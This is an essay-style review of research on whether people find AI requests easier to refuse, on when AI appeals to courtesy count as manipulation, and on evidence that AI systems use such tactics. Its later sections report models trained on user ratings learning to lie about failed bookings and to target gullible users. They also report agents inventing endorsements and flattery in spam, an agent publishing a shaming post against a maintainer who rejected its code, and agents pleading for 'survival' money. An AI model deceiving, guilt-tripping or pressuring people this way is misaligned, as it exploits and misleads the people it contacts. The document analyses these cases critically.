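The experiments took place in 2013 and 2014 and used a recorded system that was much less responsive than a modern chatbot. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites other experiments in which people cheated less in front of a robot or digital avatar that seemed aware of the situation but could not intervene. A machine that responds to what people do may bring back some discomfort that a recording does not.

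### Guilt about exploiting machines

People also seem to feel less guilty about treating a machine badly. *People Dont Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) reports this finding in its title. A related experiment in *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers* (de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch) found that people gave more money to a human than to a computer.

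Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, used games to test whether this holds outside the West. In one game, the first player can end the game immediately, with 30 points each, or trust the second player. The second player can then repay that trust, giving both players 70 points, or exploit it by taking 100 and leaving the first player with nothing. Points were worth real money. In another game, the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate.

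The researchers recruited 600 people in Japan in 2021 and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier experiment. Each person played once, with either another person or an AI. The instructions described the AI as being developed to reason like a human. Americans cooperated less with the AI than with people, and they felt bad about exploiting people but not machines. In Japan, people cooperated equally with both and felt much the same about exploiting either. The researchers had expected the Japanese participants to take advantage of machines too, though perhaps less than Americans did.

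LMU's own account of the work, *Cultural differences in exploitation of artificial agents*, attributes the difference to guilt. That is plausible, but the experiment compared two countries without varying how guilty people felt, so something else could have produced both the guilt and the choices. Karpus and colleagues also cite a review of 50 studies in which people in Japan and Korea saw robots less positively than people in Western countries did, which doesn't fit easily with the popular explanation that Japanese attitudes to robots come from a belief that objects have souls.

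If the result holds for requests, American and European experiments would underestimate how hard some people find it to refuse a machine. The result would not apply to all of East Asia, since borrowers in China paid less when an AI called. But the two results are hard to compare, because one comes from a single anonymous choice and the other from phone calls about debt.

Guilt also seems to matter more in some situations than in others. Suri and colleagues review experiments in which people trusted ChatGPT with about as much money as they would a person. In one, participants sent it 54% of their money on average, and still sent 41% after learning that it had been instructed to act selfishly. But trust depends partly on what people expect a partner to do, so they can trust a machine without feeling that they owe it anything.

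An AI agent usually acts for someone, its principal, but people may not be considerate to the agent for that person's sake. In experiments by Dvorak and colleagues (2025), which Suri and colleagues describe, fairness, trust and cooperation all fell when ChatGPT made decisions for a participant in several economic games, even though a real person's earnings were at stake. People may more easily forget that somebody will be disappointed when a machine acts for that person.

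*Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) qualifies the "machine penalty", the name some researchers use for people's lower cooperation with AI. In its mixed groups of people and AI, cooperation depended on how members behaved, not on whether they were human. People in a group may follow what the others do, much as participants in the coins task did, but when an agent asks one person for a favour, that person has no group to follow.

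### When people think the machine is a person

If people find it easier to refuse a machine when they know it is one, hiding this should increase compliance. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, tested this with more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. Human workers or chatbots phoned them with a highly structured sales pitch, which Choi and colleagues describe as an attractive offer to renew a loan. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot said at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%.

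This is the best evidence that knowing the caller is a machine matters, because the chatbot and its pitch stayed the same. An early AI's poor conversational skill can't explain the drop, since the same chatbot matched good salespeople when customers didn't know it was a machine. Customers who knew were curt and had much shorter calls. They also thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

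The 80% drop doesn't measure politeness alone. Customers could also have refused the loan because they thought the adviser knew little, and some may have stopped listening before they heard the terms. According to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, the researchers also varied when the disclosure came. Sales fell less when customers learned later that they were talking to a machine. By then they had heard more of the offer, but they had also spent time talking to what they took to be a person and may have found it awkward to back out.

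People with more experience of AI reacted less strongly to the disclosure. Far more people have used AI now than in 2019, so the effect may be smaller today. But those who have also received many unwanted automated calls may now end them sooner.

The relative drop was much larger for the loan than for the debts, where recognisable AI callers collected about a third less on the first day. One likely reason is that borrowers who don't pay face late fees and a worse credit record, whoever phones them. Someone who declines a new loan loses only the loan, so the caller's impression on them can matter more.

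Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested a longer deception as part of a study of fraud. For a week, 22 volunteers each texted with two partners they believed were human. One was a language model instructed to deny being one. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) complied with the model's request, and about four (18%) complied with the human partner's.

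The gap is uncertain because so few people took part. By a standard test for paired choices, it would be statistically significant only if all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the model's. The partners also recommended different apps, and some volunteers may have found the model's productivity app more useful than the human's puzzle app. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the ones who most enjoyed the conversations.

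The model seemed to be better company than the human partners. Volunteers sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages and rated it higher for emotional trust, and one called it "a very good listener". The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and took part during their normal working day, so they may have had less patience for small talk. After a week of such attention, a volunteer might agree to a small request because refusing would feel ungrateful, or because they trust whoever is making the recommendation. The experiment can't separate these motives.

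The study also had no group that knew about the AI, so it doesn't show how much concealing the AI helped. Experiments by Kleinert and colleagues suggest that it did help, since their AI created more closeness than a human partner only when it was labeled as human. After Gressel and colleagues revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Few had reached that conclusion during the week, and some who had become suspicious had accepted the model's explanations.

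Machines have also become harder to recognise on the phone. The ADM+S Centre (2026), an Australian research centre, reports that a radio host in Brisbane took several minutes to realise that "Daniel", who had called about selling property, was a voice assistant. One anecdote can't show how often this happens, but the synthetic voices in the debt experiments were apparently recognisable as machines.

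### Why the results differ

The coins task and the loan calls both changed only what people believed about the source, yet the coins task showed no difference and the loan calls showed a very large one. The obvious contrast is that the loan customers had somebody on the line. Turning down a human caller means disappointing them directly, whereas in the coins task nobody was waiting to see who pressed "Stop". The debt collection and coin-flipping results fit the same account, because in both cases people could expect a human to react to what they said.

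Beliefs about competence are the main rival explanation. They would explain why disclosure hurt a loan offer, which depends on trusting the caller, but didn't affect compliance with an arbitrary rule, which required no trust. They don't explain why people lied more to an online form or a recorded voice, since a machine needs no competence to write down a number. Both explanations are probably partly right, but we can't tell from the loan calls how much of the lost business was due to each.

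People therefore seem to find it easier to refuse a machine than a person when they know it is a machine, at least in a short exchange with a stranger. The likely exceptions are people who feel close to the machine and people in places where exploiting a machine feels wrong. Who makes a request should also matter less when people would grant it on its merits.

Newer research has mostly studied how AI changes people's opinions. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI can change people's minds more effectively than expert human persuaders in typed conversation. This doesn't mean AI is harder to refuse, because a good argument can persuade people without any pressure to be polite.

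Some comparisons also give the human persuader little chance to exert social pressure. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing for immigration, while others discussed the topic with a chatbot. The viewers couldn't disappoint the speaker by disagreeing, because the speaker couldn't hear them. The chatbots also wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, against 68 from the participant, so they had much more time to present information than the speaker in the video.

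*Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025) is a registered plan for a field experiment in which a language-model agent phones people to arrange appointments for a large technology company. The agent gives its name and the purpose of the call, and in one of the two versions it also explains why the company is using an AI. The experiment can test whether a justification makes people more cooperative, but it has no human caller for comparison, so it can't show whether people find a machine easier to refuse than a person.

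No published experiment appears to have compared responses to a current voice agent and a person asking for the same substantial favour, with only some participants knowing which was asking. Such an experiment would show whether better conversation can make up for the loss of social pressure. It would also need to record what people did afterwards, since the difference in promises accounted for only part of the difference in payments in the debt experiments.

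Its results might not last. Choi and colleagues suggest that once people can no longer tell an AI caller from a human one, they may assume that every caller is an AI. People would then become less cooperative with human callers too, and a company would gain little by hiding that its callers are AIs.

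## When does an appeal to courtesy become manipulation?

Few would defend a chatbot that deceives people by pretending to be a person. Appeals are harder to judge when they come from a machine that nobody mistakes for a person. Such a machine might say "please", thank people or claim to be lonely, and philosophers disagree about which appeals of this kind are manipulative.

### What counts as manipulation

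The philosopher Robert Noggle surveys the main accounts of manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which he revised in March 2026. In his running example, Irving has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons, so he charms her, nags her, makes her feel guilty or threatens to sulk. People commonly call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to find a definition that covers them and leaves out ordinary tact.

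On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Read strictly, this means influencing behaviour without engaging the person's deliberation at all, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Neither Irving's methods nor a chatbot's plea works like that, since the user reads the plea and decides what to do. A looser reading covers any non-rational influence, which is too broad because it would include dressing smartly for a job interview. If the CASA theory were right that people apply politeness norms to machines mindlessly, a chatbot's "please" might come close to bypassing reason, but the experiments on courtesy to computers provide little evidence that people do this.

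*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people don't consciously notice and couldn't easily discover. This definition fits an app that quietly rearranges what it shows people, but it fits guilt trips badly because they are easy to notice. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator only has to hide the intention, but a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone doesn't hide that either. AI researchers still use the idea of hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective hidden from them.

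The trickery account extends the idea of deception beyond false beliefs. In 1996, Noggle defined manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation, like guilt over something harmless. Claudia Mills similarly describes the manipulator as offering "bad reasons, disguised as good". Philosophers disagree about whether the reasons must actually be bad or whether the manipulator only has to think they are. The difference matters for a chatbot, which may not have an opinion about its reasons. The trickery account also leaves out some of Irving's methods, since a threat to sulk can be sincere.

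Sulking fits better with the idea that manipulation is pressure short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who agrees to take a drug only because the doctor would otherwise be upset. The patient could refuse, but it would be awkward. In the condition v + s > c, the doctor has raised s, the social penalty for refusing. But almost every request made in person raises s a little, so pressure alone can't distinguish manipulation from ordinary asking. Joel Rudinow offers a narrower version, in which pressure is manipulative only if the manipulator aims it at a weakness that he thinks will leave the target unable to resist.

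Noggle has since argued that trickery and pressure both work by inducing mistakes. Trickery gives people a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure gets them to act against their own better judgment. But giving in to awkwardness is not always a mistake. Someone who would pay three dollars to avoid the embarrassment of refusing makes a sensible choice in the circumstances by giving one dollar. Giving in looks more like a mistake if the embarrassment comes from a false belief, such as that a machine will be hurt.

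Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition of manipulation will work. He counts much of what people do to smooth over awkwardness as manipulation, so he sees no sharp line between it and courtesy. He also argues that manipulation is not typically bad, so on his view, calling something manipulative doesn't settle whether it is wrong.

### Systems that may have no intentions

Irving means to influence Tonya. A chatbot may not mean anything, and its designers may never have wanted it to plead. Carroll, Ashton and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, therefore define manipulation by how a system behaves. It manipulates if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human", and does so intentionally and covertly. The definition has three parts:

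- An incentive exists if the behaviour increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent means that one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, whatever is happening inside it.
- Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of the specific ways in which the system is trying to change them.

The definition doesn't require harm, but it does depend on a pattern of influence. In one example, a system that only looks up its responses in a fixed table manipulates if it covertly influences everyone it meets in many settings, but probably not if it happens to influence one person once. By that standard, a single sad message from a companion app proves little. If the app sends one whenever its user tries to leave, it behaves much more like a system with an incentive to keep people talking.

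Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that any behaviour serves some imaginable objective, so they suggest considering only objectives that describe the behaviour more simply than a list of everything the system did. The objective "keep the user talking" would easily pass that test.

Covertness is a harder criterion to apply. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion when people know about it and accept it, and coercion when they know about it and give in without accepting it. An open guilt trip would then be coercion, which is far too strong a word for a sad message. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, use guilt trips to argue that covertness is a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation. One could defend the definition by arguing that users can notice a plea without knowing that the system learned to make it because it works, and so be unaware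 of the specific way the system is influencing them.

Michael Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence, whether or not it is secret. The manipulator doesn't care whether the method shows people any reason to do what the manipulator wants. A company could be guilty of this if it trained a chatbot to raise donations and never checked how the chatbot did it.

### Does anyone owe a machine courtesy?

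A simple argument, based on the trickery account, implies that every machine that gets its way by appealing to courtesy is manipulative:

1. People owe courtesy only to beings with face or feelings.
2. The machine has neither, or gives people no good reason to think it has.
3. Its appeal to courtesy therefore offers a reason that does not exist.
4. Getting compliance by offering a reason that does not exist is manipulative.

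At least one premise of this argument seems too strong, because the argument implies that a ticket machine does something wrong when its "please" persuades someone to stand aside for the next customer.

People can have reasons to be courteous to things without feelings. In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) note that we may have a duty to the owner of a car to treat the car well. Similarly, people may owe it to an agent's principal to treat the agent courteously. Courtesy can also express a person's character. Schwitzgebel and Sebo cite Kate Darling, who draws on Kant's discussion of animals to suggest that people who are habitually callous to lifelike machines may become callous to people and animals too. They add that there is not yet enough research to know whether this happens.

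Neither reason gives a machine much claim to compliance, though. Good character requires only that a refusal be considerate, and "no, thank you" is enough. Consideration for the principal can be a reason to say yes, but it is only as strong as the principal's real stake. A customer waiting for medicine is a good reason to help a robot, but the robot's apparent fear probably isn't. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *AI systems must not confuse users about their sentience or moral status*, similarly accepts that people may have grounds to treat some non-conscious systems well, provided they aren't confused about what those grounds are.

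Darling's suggestion is also an argument against machines that plead. A user who refuses such a machine has to practise ignoring apparent distress, and Schwitzgebel and Sebo worry that regularly suppressing sympathetic impulses could be dangerous.

The premise that machines lack feelings is more contested. Schwitzgebel wrote in 2023 that experts generally agreed that existing systems were not sentient to any meaningful degree. Mustafa Suleyman (2026), who runs Microsoft's AI division, states in *A warning about 'model welfare'* that AIs do not feel, experience or suffer. He attacks Anthropic for training its model Claude on a "constitution" that calls Claude's moral status deeply uncertain.

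Others doubt that feelings are the right thing to look for. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that personhood, more than sentience, is likely to matter morally in AI systems. If that is right, a machine might have something like face without feelings. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) objects that any ethical framework that demands verified inner states will exclude all current AI by design, and it proposes one based on relationships. But if a bond alone could give an AI companion a claim on its user, the company behind the app could create that claim by encouraging attachment, then profit when the user honoured it.

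The weaker claim in the premise, that the machine gives no good reason to think it has feelings, is easier to defend. A company can train a system to say it is lonely whether or not it feels anything. As Schwitzgebel and Sebo point out, a company could also train a suffering system to say it was content. Robert Long, who founded Eleos AI to study AI welfare, takes the possibility of AI suffering seriously, but he told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that there are reasons to wonder "Do you really, though?" when a model makes such claims.

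Schwitzgebel imagines Sam, who loses a job and can no longer afford the subscription for Joy, an AI companion so advanced that she might be conscious. Joy reacts with apparent terror and says deletion would be death. Sam may owe Joy a real sacrifice if she has feelings, but would otherwise be upending a life "for a mirage". Sam can't tell from Joy's terror whether she has feelings, because her makers designed her to seem sentient either way.

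Schwitzgebel's remedy is to avoid building systems whose moral standing is unclear and to train non-conscious ones to deny having feelings. Suleyman (2025), in *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, likewise wants AI that never claims to feel guilt or jealousy and does not "trigger human empathy circuits by claiming it suffers". *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) objects to training systems simply to deny such things, because people might then stay sceptical after the evidence had changed, and recommends measured answers instead. Schwitzgebel and Sebo also worry about designs that draw too little sympathy, such as a sentient AI that longs to live but can only display a notice that deletion will cancel its tasks.

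Another difficulty with designing AI to draw only the sympathy it deserves is that, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, somebody must first be able to assess the system's moral standing with reasonable confidence. The paper advises that, until this is possible, designers avoid interfaces that encourage people to infer feelings from humanlike behaviour.

These writers disagree about what a chatbot should say when a user asks whether it has feelings. They could still agree that it shouldn't mention feelings to win a favour, because it can give a measured answer to that question without ever doing so. A company that sincerely believed its companion chatbot could suffer should tell customers before they subscribe, instead of leaving the chatbot to raise the subject when they try to cancel.

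The third premise fails for many polite requests because they don't depend on the machine's feelings. In Brown and Levinson's terms, a polite request usually protects the hearer's negative face by acknowledging that their time is their own. A machine can do this without having a face of its own, so the ticket machine's "please" is harmless. An AI companion's "Don't leave me" may not be, because it makes the hearer responsible for protecting the machine.

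The fourth premise is also too strong, since people sometimes offer a bad reason in good faith. A volunteer who tells people that an appeal closes tonight, and wrongly believes it, is mistaken, not manipulative. Good faith is hard to define for a chatbot, but we can ask whether the system, or the company that trained it, fits its appeals to the facts or only to what gets people to comply.

The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that a machine manipulates people when it gets them to comply by implying that it has feelings or needs, they have no good reason to believe it does, and neither its behaviour nor its maker's shows any concern for whether this is true. Users who know better may still be affected. Some of the people who spared the robot Nao felt sorry for it, although they knew it was a robot. On the trickery account, causing an emotion that doesn't fit the situation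 is enough for manipulation, even without a false belief.

### Four cases

A delivery robot stuck behind a bin says, "Please could you move this? I can't get past." On almost any account, this is an ordinary request, because the robot really is stuck, a customer is waiting, and passers-by can walk on. The company gets free labour from strangers, which may be unfair, but the strangers can see what they are doing and why. Adding a frightened whimper would make the request manipulative. *Robots and AI are not one moral category* distinguishes a machine's moral status from its moral appearance, which depends on the cues that lead people to infer a mind. A whimper would strengthen the robot's moral appearance without changing its moral status, so anyone who stopped to help only because of it would be acting on a bad reason.

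An AI companion that tells a lonely user "I need you" is a much clearer case of manipulation. If it has no needs, the reason it gives is false, and the plea puts pressure on the user either way. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises De Freitas's argument that companions appear to require care as well as provide it, so users can come to feel responsible for them. The user can see the plea but may not realise that it also serves the company, which earns money when they stay.

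The company could reply that the user knows it is a story. Schwitzgebel and Sebo accept that people can mourn a character in a game without being confused, as long as their ordinary attitudes return when they stop playing. "I need you" may therefore be fine as a line in a romance the user has chosen. It is harder to defend when the user steps outside the story to cancel a subscription or go to bed. Schwitzgebel and Sebo describe a parent who feels inclined to buy luxury features for a chatbot with money that should pay for a child's emergency dental care.

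A charity's chatbot opens with "Thank you for your generosity! How much would you like to give?" The charity and its cause are real, and the chatbot says nothing about its own feelings. But it thanks people for a decision they haven't made, so anyone who declines has to reject the compliment too. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry included a similar tactic among Irving's methods, in which he does Tonya a small favour so that she feels obliged. Premature thanks are no reason to give, and the charity presumably uses them because they make refusing awkward. This is mild manipulation on the pressure account and arguably on the trickery account. The tactic would be much the same if a human fundraiser used it, so an appeal to courtesy can be manipulative even when the asker has feelings.

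The hardest case is a manager's agent that writes to a colleague, "Priya would be so grateful if you could cover Friday." Unlike the agent, Priya has face to protect, and the colleague may owe her some consideration. The message is an ordinary request sent through a machine if Priya asked for the favour and would be grateful. But if the agent made up her gratitude because grateful messages get more replies, it has tricked the colleague, perhaps without Priya's knowledge. Priya could still be at fault even if she didn't know. Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate by wanting a result and being reckless about how they get it, which would describe a manager who told an agent to fill the shift and never looked at its messages.

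The message would also put more pressure on someone who reports to Priya than on one of her peers, because she has more power over them. An agent that had learned which employees never say no, and always asked them first, would be manipulative in Rudinow's sense even if everything it wrote was true.

### A working test

Whether a request exploits a politeness norm depends on what counts as its merits. These should include everything true that the person cares about, so Priya's real disappointment counts and her invented gratitude doesn't. That suggests a question to ask of any request:

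*Would the person still agree if they knew who wanted this and why, and could say no without anyone or anything reacting?*

An appeal to courtesy becomes norm exploitation when the asker chooses words that hide the truth or make refusing harder, and the person would not have agreed to an equally polite request that was truthful and easy to refuse. If the person would have agreed to that version too, the courtesy was only good manners. Both versions should use the same polite wording. Comparing a polite request with a blunt one would be misleading, because people may agree to the polite one just because it treats them with respect.

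A company could run the test as an experiment. Suppose 60 of 100 users agree to a chatbot's request. Another 100 users see the same request with a plain statement of what the company gains and a button that lets them decline without replying, and 45 agree. If the gap isn't due to chance, roughly 15 of the original 60 agreed because they had a false impression or felt uncomfortable refusing.

That figure could be too high, because an easy way out also helps people avoid things they ought to do. A colleague who owes Priya a shift might still press the button. The company could check by letting people who agreed to the original request withdraw privately a day later. Those who agreed only to avoid an awkward moment would be more likely to withdraw than those who thought the request was fair.

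Users can't run an experiment on themselves, and people are bad at predicting their own compliance, but they can restate the request in the principal's name. "The restaurant would like you to move the bin so that your neighbour gets dinner" is still a fair request. "The company would like you to stay up and keep chatting" is much easier to refuse than "I need you". If AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, this restatement would leave those interests out, but people would need better evidence of them than the request itself.

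## Do AI systems use these tactics without being told to?

Priya's agent could have invented her gratitude without being told to. An AI system can come to exploit politeness norms in at least three ways. Its operator, the person or company running it, may ask for the tactic. Training may reward the system for pleasing users or keeping them talking, which reinforces any tactic that does either. Or the system may have a goal that depends on other people and, because it learned to write from human text, write what a person with that goal would write.

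Instructions probably explain much of the flattery in people's inboxes now. Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, reports a sharp increase in emails that seem to come from prompts asking an AI to find 500 writers, bloggers or video makers and send each a customised message promoting the sender's project. Sloan is guessing at the prompt from the emails, but the guess is plausible. A person could have written the same emails more slowly. The other two routes are harder to trace because they can create pressure that nobody intended.

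### What training on user ratings can teach

Developers can train a chatbot on the ratings that its users give it, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings cost nothing to collect, but people sometimes approve of replies that are bad for them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this kind of training to see what a model would learn. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeated four steps until the ratings stopped rising:

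1. The model talked to simulated users, drawing on about 128,000 opening situations that another model had written.
2. A language model playing the user rated the replies.
3. Training made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely.
4. The updated model began a new round of conversations.

There were four kinds of conversation:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
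|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To lie that it had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

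The model had behaved well in almost all of these situations before training. It picked up the harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

Most real users would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with only a small share of "gameable" users, who gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to single them out when the notes did not call them gullible.

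Targeting like this is hard to detect. On average, a random sample of 50 conversations would include about one with a gameable user, and a test using a standard list of questions might find none. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

Two remedies helped only in part. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the models' test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations before each round. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model being trained learned to steer people away from booking instead.

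No real users took part, and the researchers call the advice setting unrealistic. The model learned to agree, lie and leave things out rather than to plead or make people feel guilty, as one would expect when the simulated users rewarded pleasing answers. A company that rewarded long conversations would probably strengthen other tactics, perhaps including the pleas that the Harvard team found in companion apps. That audit could not show how the companies had trained their chatbots.

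Some evidence also comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human evaluators' ratings taught models to convince the evaluators that wrong answers were right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot too flattering. In its own review, the company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

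### Benchmarks that score the tactics

Several benchmarks (standard sets of prompts for comparing models) now score this kind of behaviour. *DarkBench* (2025) put 660 prompts to 14 models and looked for six kinds of manipulative design, including sycophancy and attempts to retain the user. Other language models judged the replies, and people checked samples of their judgments. The prompts were designed to provoke each behaviour, so the scores measure how easily it can be provoked, not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

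*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested how models respond when users treat them as companions. It put 368 prompts to Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4, and classified each reply as reinforcing companionship, keeping a boundary or doing neither. Reinforcing replies were much more common than boundary-keeping ones in all four models. This is closer to default behaviour, because nobody told the models to encourage attachment. But reinforcing companionship is broader than manipulation, since a reply can be warm without pressuring the user.

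The original INTIMA scores came from a single judge model. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applied the same measures with three judge models and focused on sycophancy, humanlike self-description, isolating the user and keeping the user engaged. The judges rated each behaviour low, medium or high, and all three disagreed in only about 1.6% of cases. Using three judges makes the scores more consistent, but language models can all miss the same things.

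These benchmarks score what models write. They can't show whether a real person would have stayed longer or agreed to anything.

### Google DeepMind's study with people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both the tactics and their effects. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read information cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with a model, Gemini 3 Pro, that had a hidden goal of winning them over. In half of these conversations, the model was told to use manipulative tactics. In the other half, it had the same goal but was told only not to deceive people or invent facts.

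A language model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false urgency and pressure to conform. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they did not. Guilt was among the three most common tactics. The researchers had checked the model's labels against thousands of human annotations.

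If each reply independently had an 8.8% chance of containing one of these tactics, about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one (1 − 0.912⁵). The true share is probably lower, since a model that has used guilt once may well use it again with the same person.

The 8.8% isn't a default rate either, because the model was still trying to persuade people of a position, and it had a hidden goal in every group. The experiment therefore shows that the model can manipulate when asked and sometimes does so when asked only to persuade. It can't show how often the model would manipulate someone who only wanted help with an everyday task, such as a recipe.

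Talking to the model changed some of people's behaviour. People who discussed a policy with it were more willing to sign a petition than those who read the cards, but not detectably more willing to donate part of their bonus. Those who discussed investments were more likely to stake a bonus on their chosen strategy. In the supplement experiments, the researchers detected no change in behaviour.

Telling the model to manipulate people had no detectable effect on any of these actions, although it did affect some beliefs about investments and supplements. The model may therefore have influenced behaviour mostly through ordinary argument, or because people found a conversation more engaging than a set of cards.

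Appeals to guilt or fear were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour. They may have put people off, or the model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting. Either way, the result is consistent with the Harvard experiment, in which guilt did not explain why people kept talking to Jessie.

### Thank-you emails to strangers

Some agents have contacted people nobody told them to contact. AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, gives a group of AI agents open-ended goals and lets the public watch. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces the agents' instructions for 22 to 26 December. They were to do as many acts of kindness as they could for a variety of people, and an act would count only if the person confirmed appreciating it. The organisers did not mention thank-you emails, but this rule gave the agents a reason to approach many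 people and try to get grateful replies.

The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails thanking programmers and teachers for their work. One agent found a way to get the addresses of programmers who had hidden them. The only confirmed positive reply came from a chair-caning business in Canada, according to an AI-written summary of the log, which may contain errors. The programmer Dan Abramov complained that spamming people "is not actually a 'kindness'", and Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, replied "Stop." Another well-known programmer, Rob Pike, was furious. Willison, a software developer, traced the email Pike received to the project, and Gizmodo quotes the project's co-creator as accepting that it had been "a strong negative experience" for Pike. The organisers then banned the agents from emailing anyone who had not written to them first.

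A thank-you note contains no request, but ignoring one from a person is awkward. Few of these recipients seem to have felt obliged to answer the agents.

Earlier in 2025, the same project's agents came closer to exploiting politeness norms. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how its Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, first to promote a tool for people in poverty and then a puzzle game. The agents made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails arrived. One agent told the maker of a video channel that it had followed the channel "for years". After the charity Heifer International turned the tool down, several agents told other organisations that Heifer had endorsed it.

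The project's staff found no stated intention to lie in the agents' recorded reasoning. A plausible explanation is that the agents included praise and endorsements, true or not, because promotional emails usually contain them. But Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all of them truthful.

### Shaming someone who said no

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, declined it because the project requires a human who understands the code to stand behind each contribution. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. It had looked up his past work and personal information, and it used them to argue that he was "better than this". Shambaugh describes the incident in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

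The post attacked Shambaugh's face, or public self-image, to make him regret his refusal. It was not polite, but it used the same social cost of refusing (s) that makes polite requests hard to decline.

The agent's anonymous operator later came forward, and another post on The Shamblog reproduces their statement. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When it reported comments from other people, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Its personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Don't stand down" and not to be obnoxious. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted alone, 20% that the operator directed it and 5% that a human had pretended to be an agent.

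If the operator's account is true, the agent's combative manner came from its instructions, but it chose the target itself. Human writing includes many angry posts by people whose work was rejected, so the agent had plenty of examples to imitate.

The pressure did not get the code accepted. Shambaugh explains that the maintainers later decided the improvement wasn't worth having, whoever had written it. The agent eventually apologised. But about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its post.

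### Agents that beg

By September 2026, agents were asking strangers for money. Many came from iLands, a platform where users create agents that must earn money to keep running. Smith (2026), a journalist who had heard from at least six of them in two days, shared an explanation by the platform's founder, Kaixin Tang. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, worth about $3 to $10 of computing, and the average agent spends 230 tokens a day. At that rate, the starting tokens last two to six weeks. An agent that runs out enters "Deep Rest", which Tang describes as a recoverable state.

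*AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an email in which an agent called Yun complained that it had received no orders in 26 days and called looking for work "a survival mechanic for me". Yun's profile picture resembled a child. If Tang's description is accurate, "survival" overstates what Yun stood to lose, and pity would have been a bad reason to pay it.

Some of the agents chose recipients who might take such a plea seriously. Jeff Sebo, whose work with Schwitzgebel on emotional design came up earlier, received about 40 emails in a week. He told Koebler, for *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (2026), that nearly all opened by mentioning his research on AI consciousness and welfare. Most then asked for a donation or payment for work.

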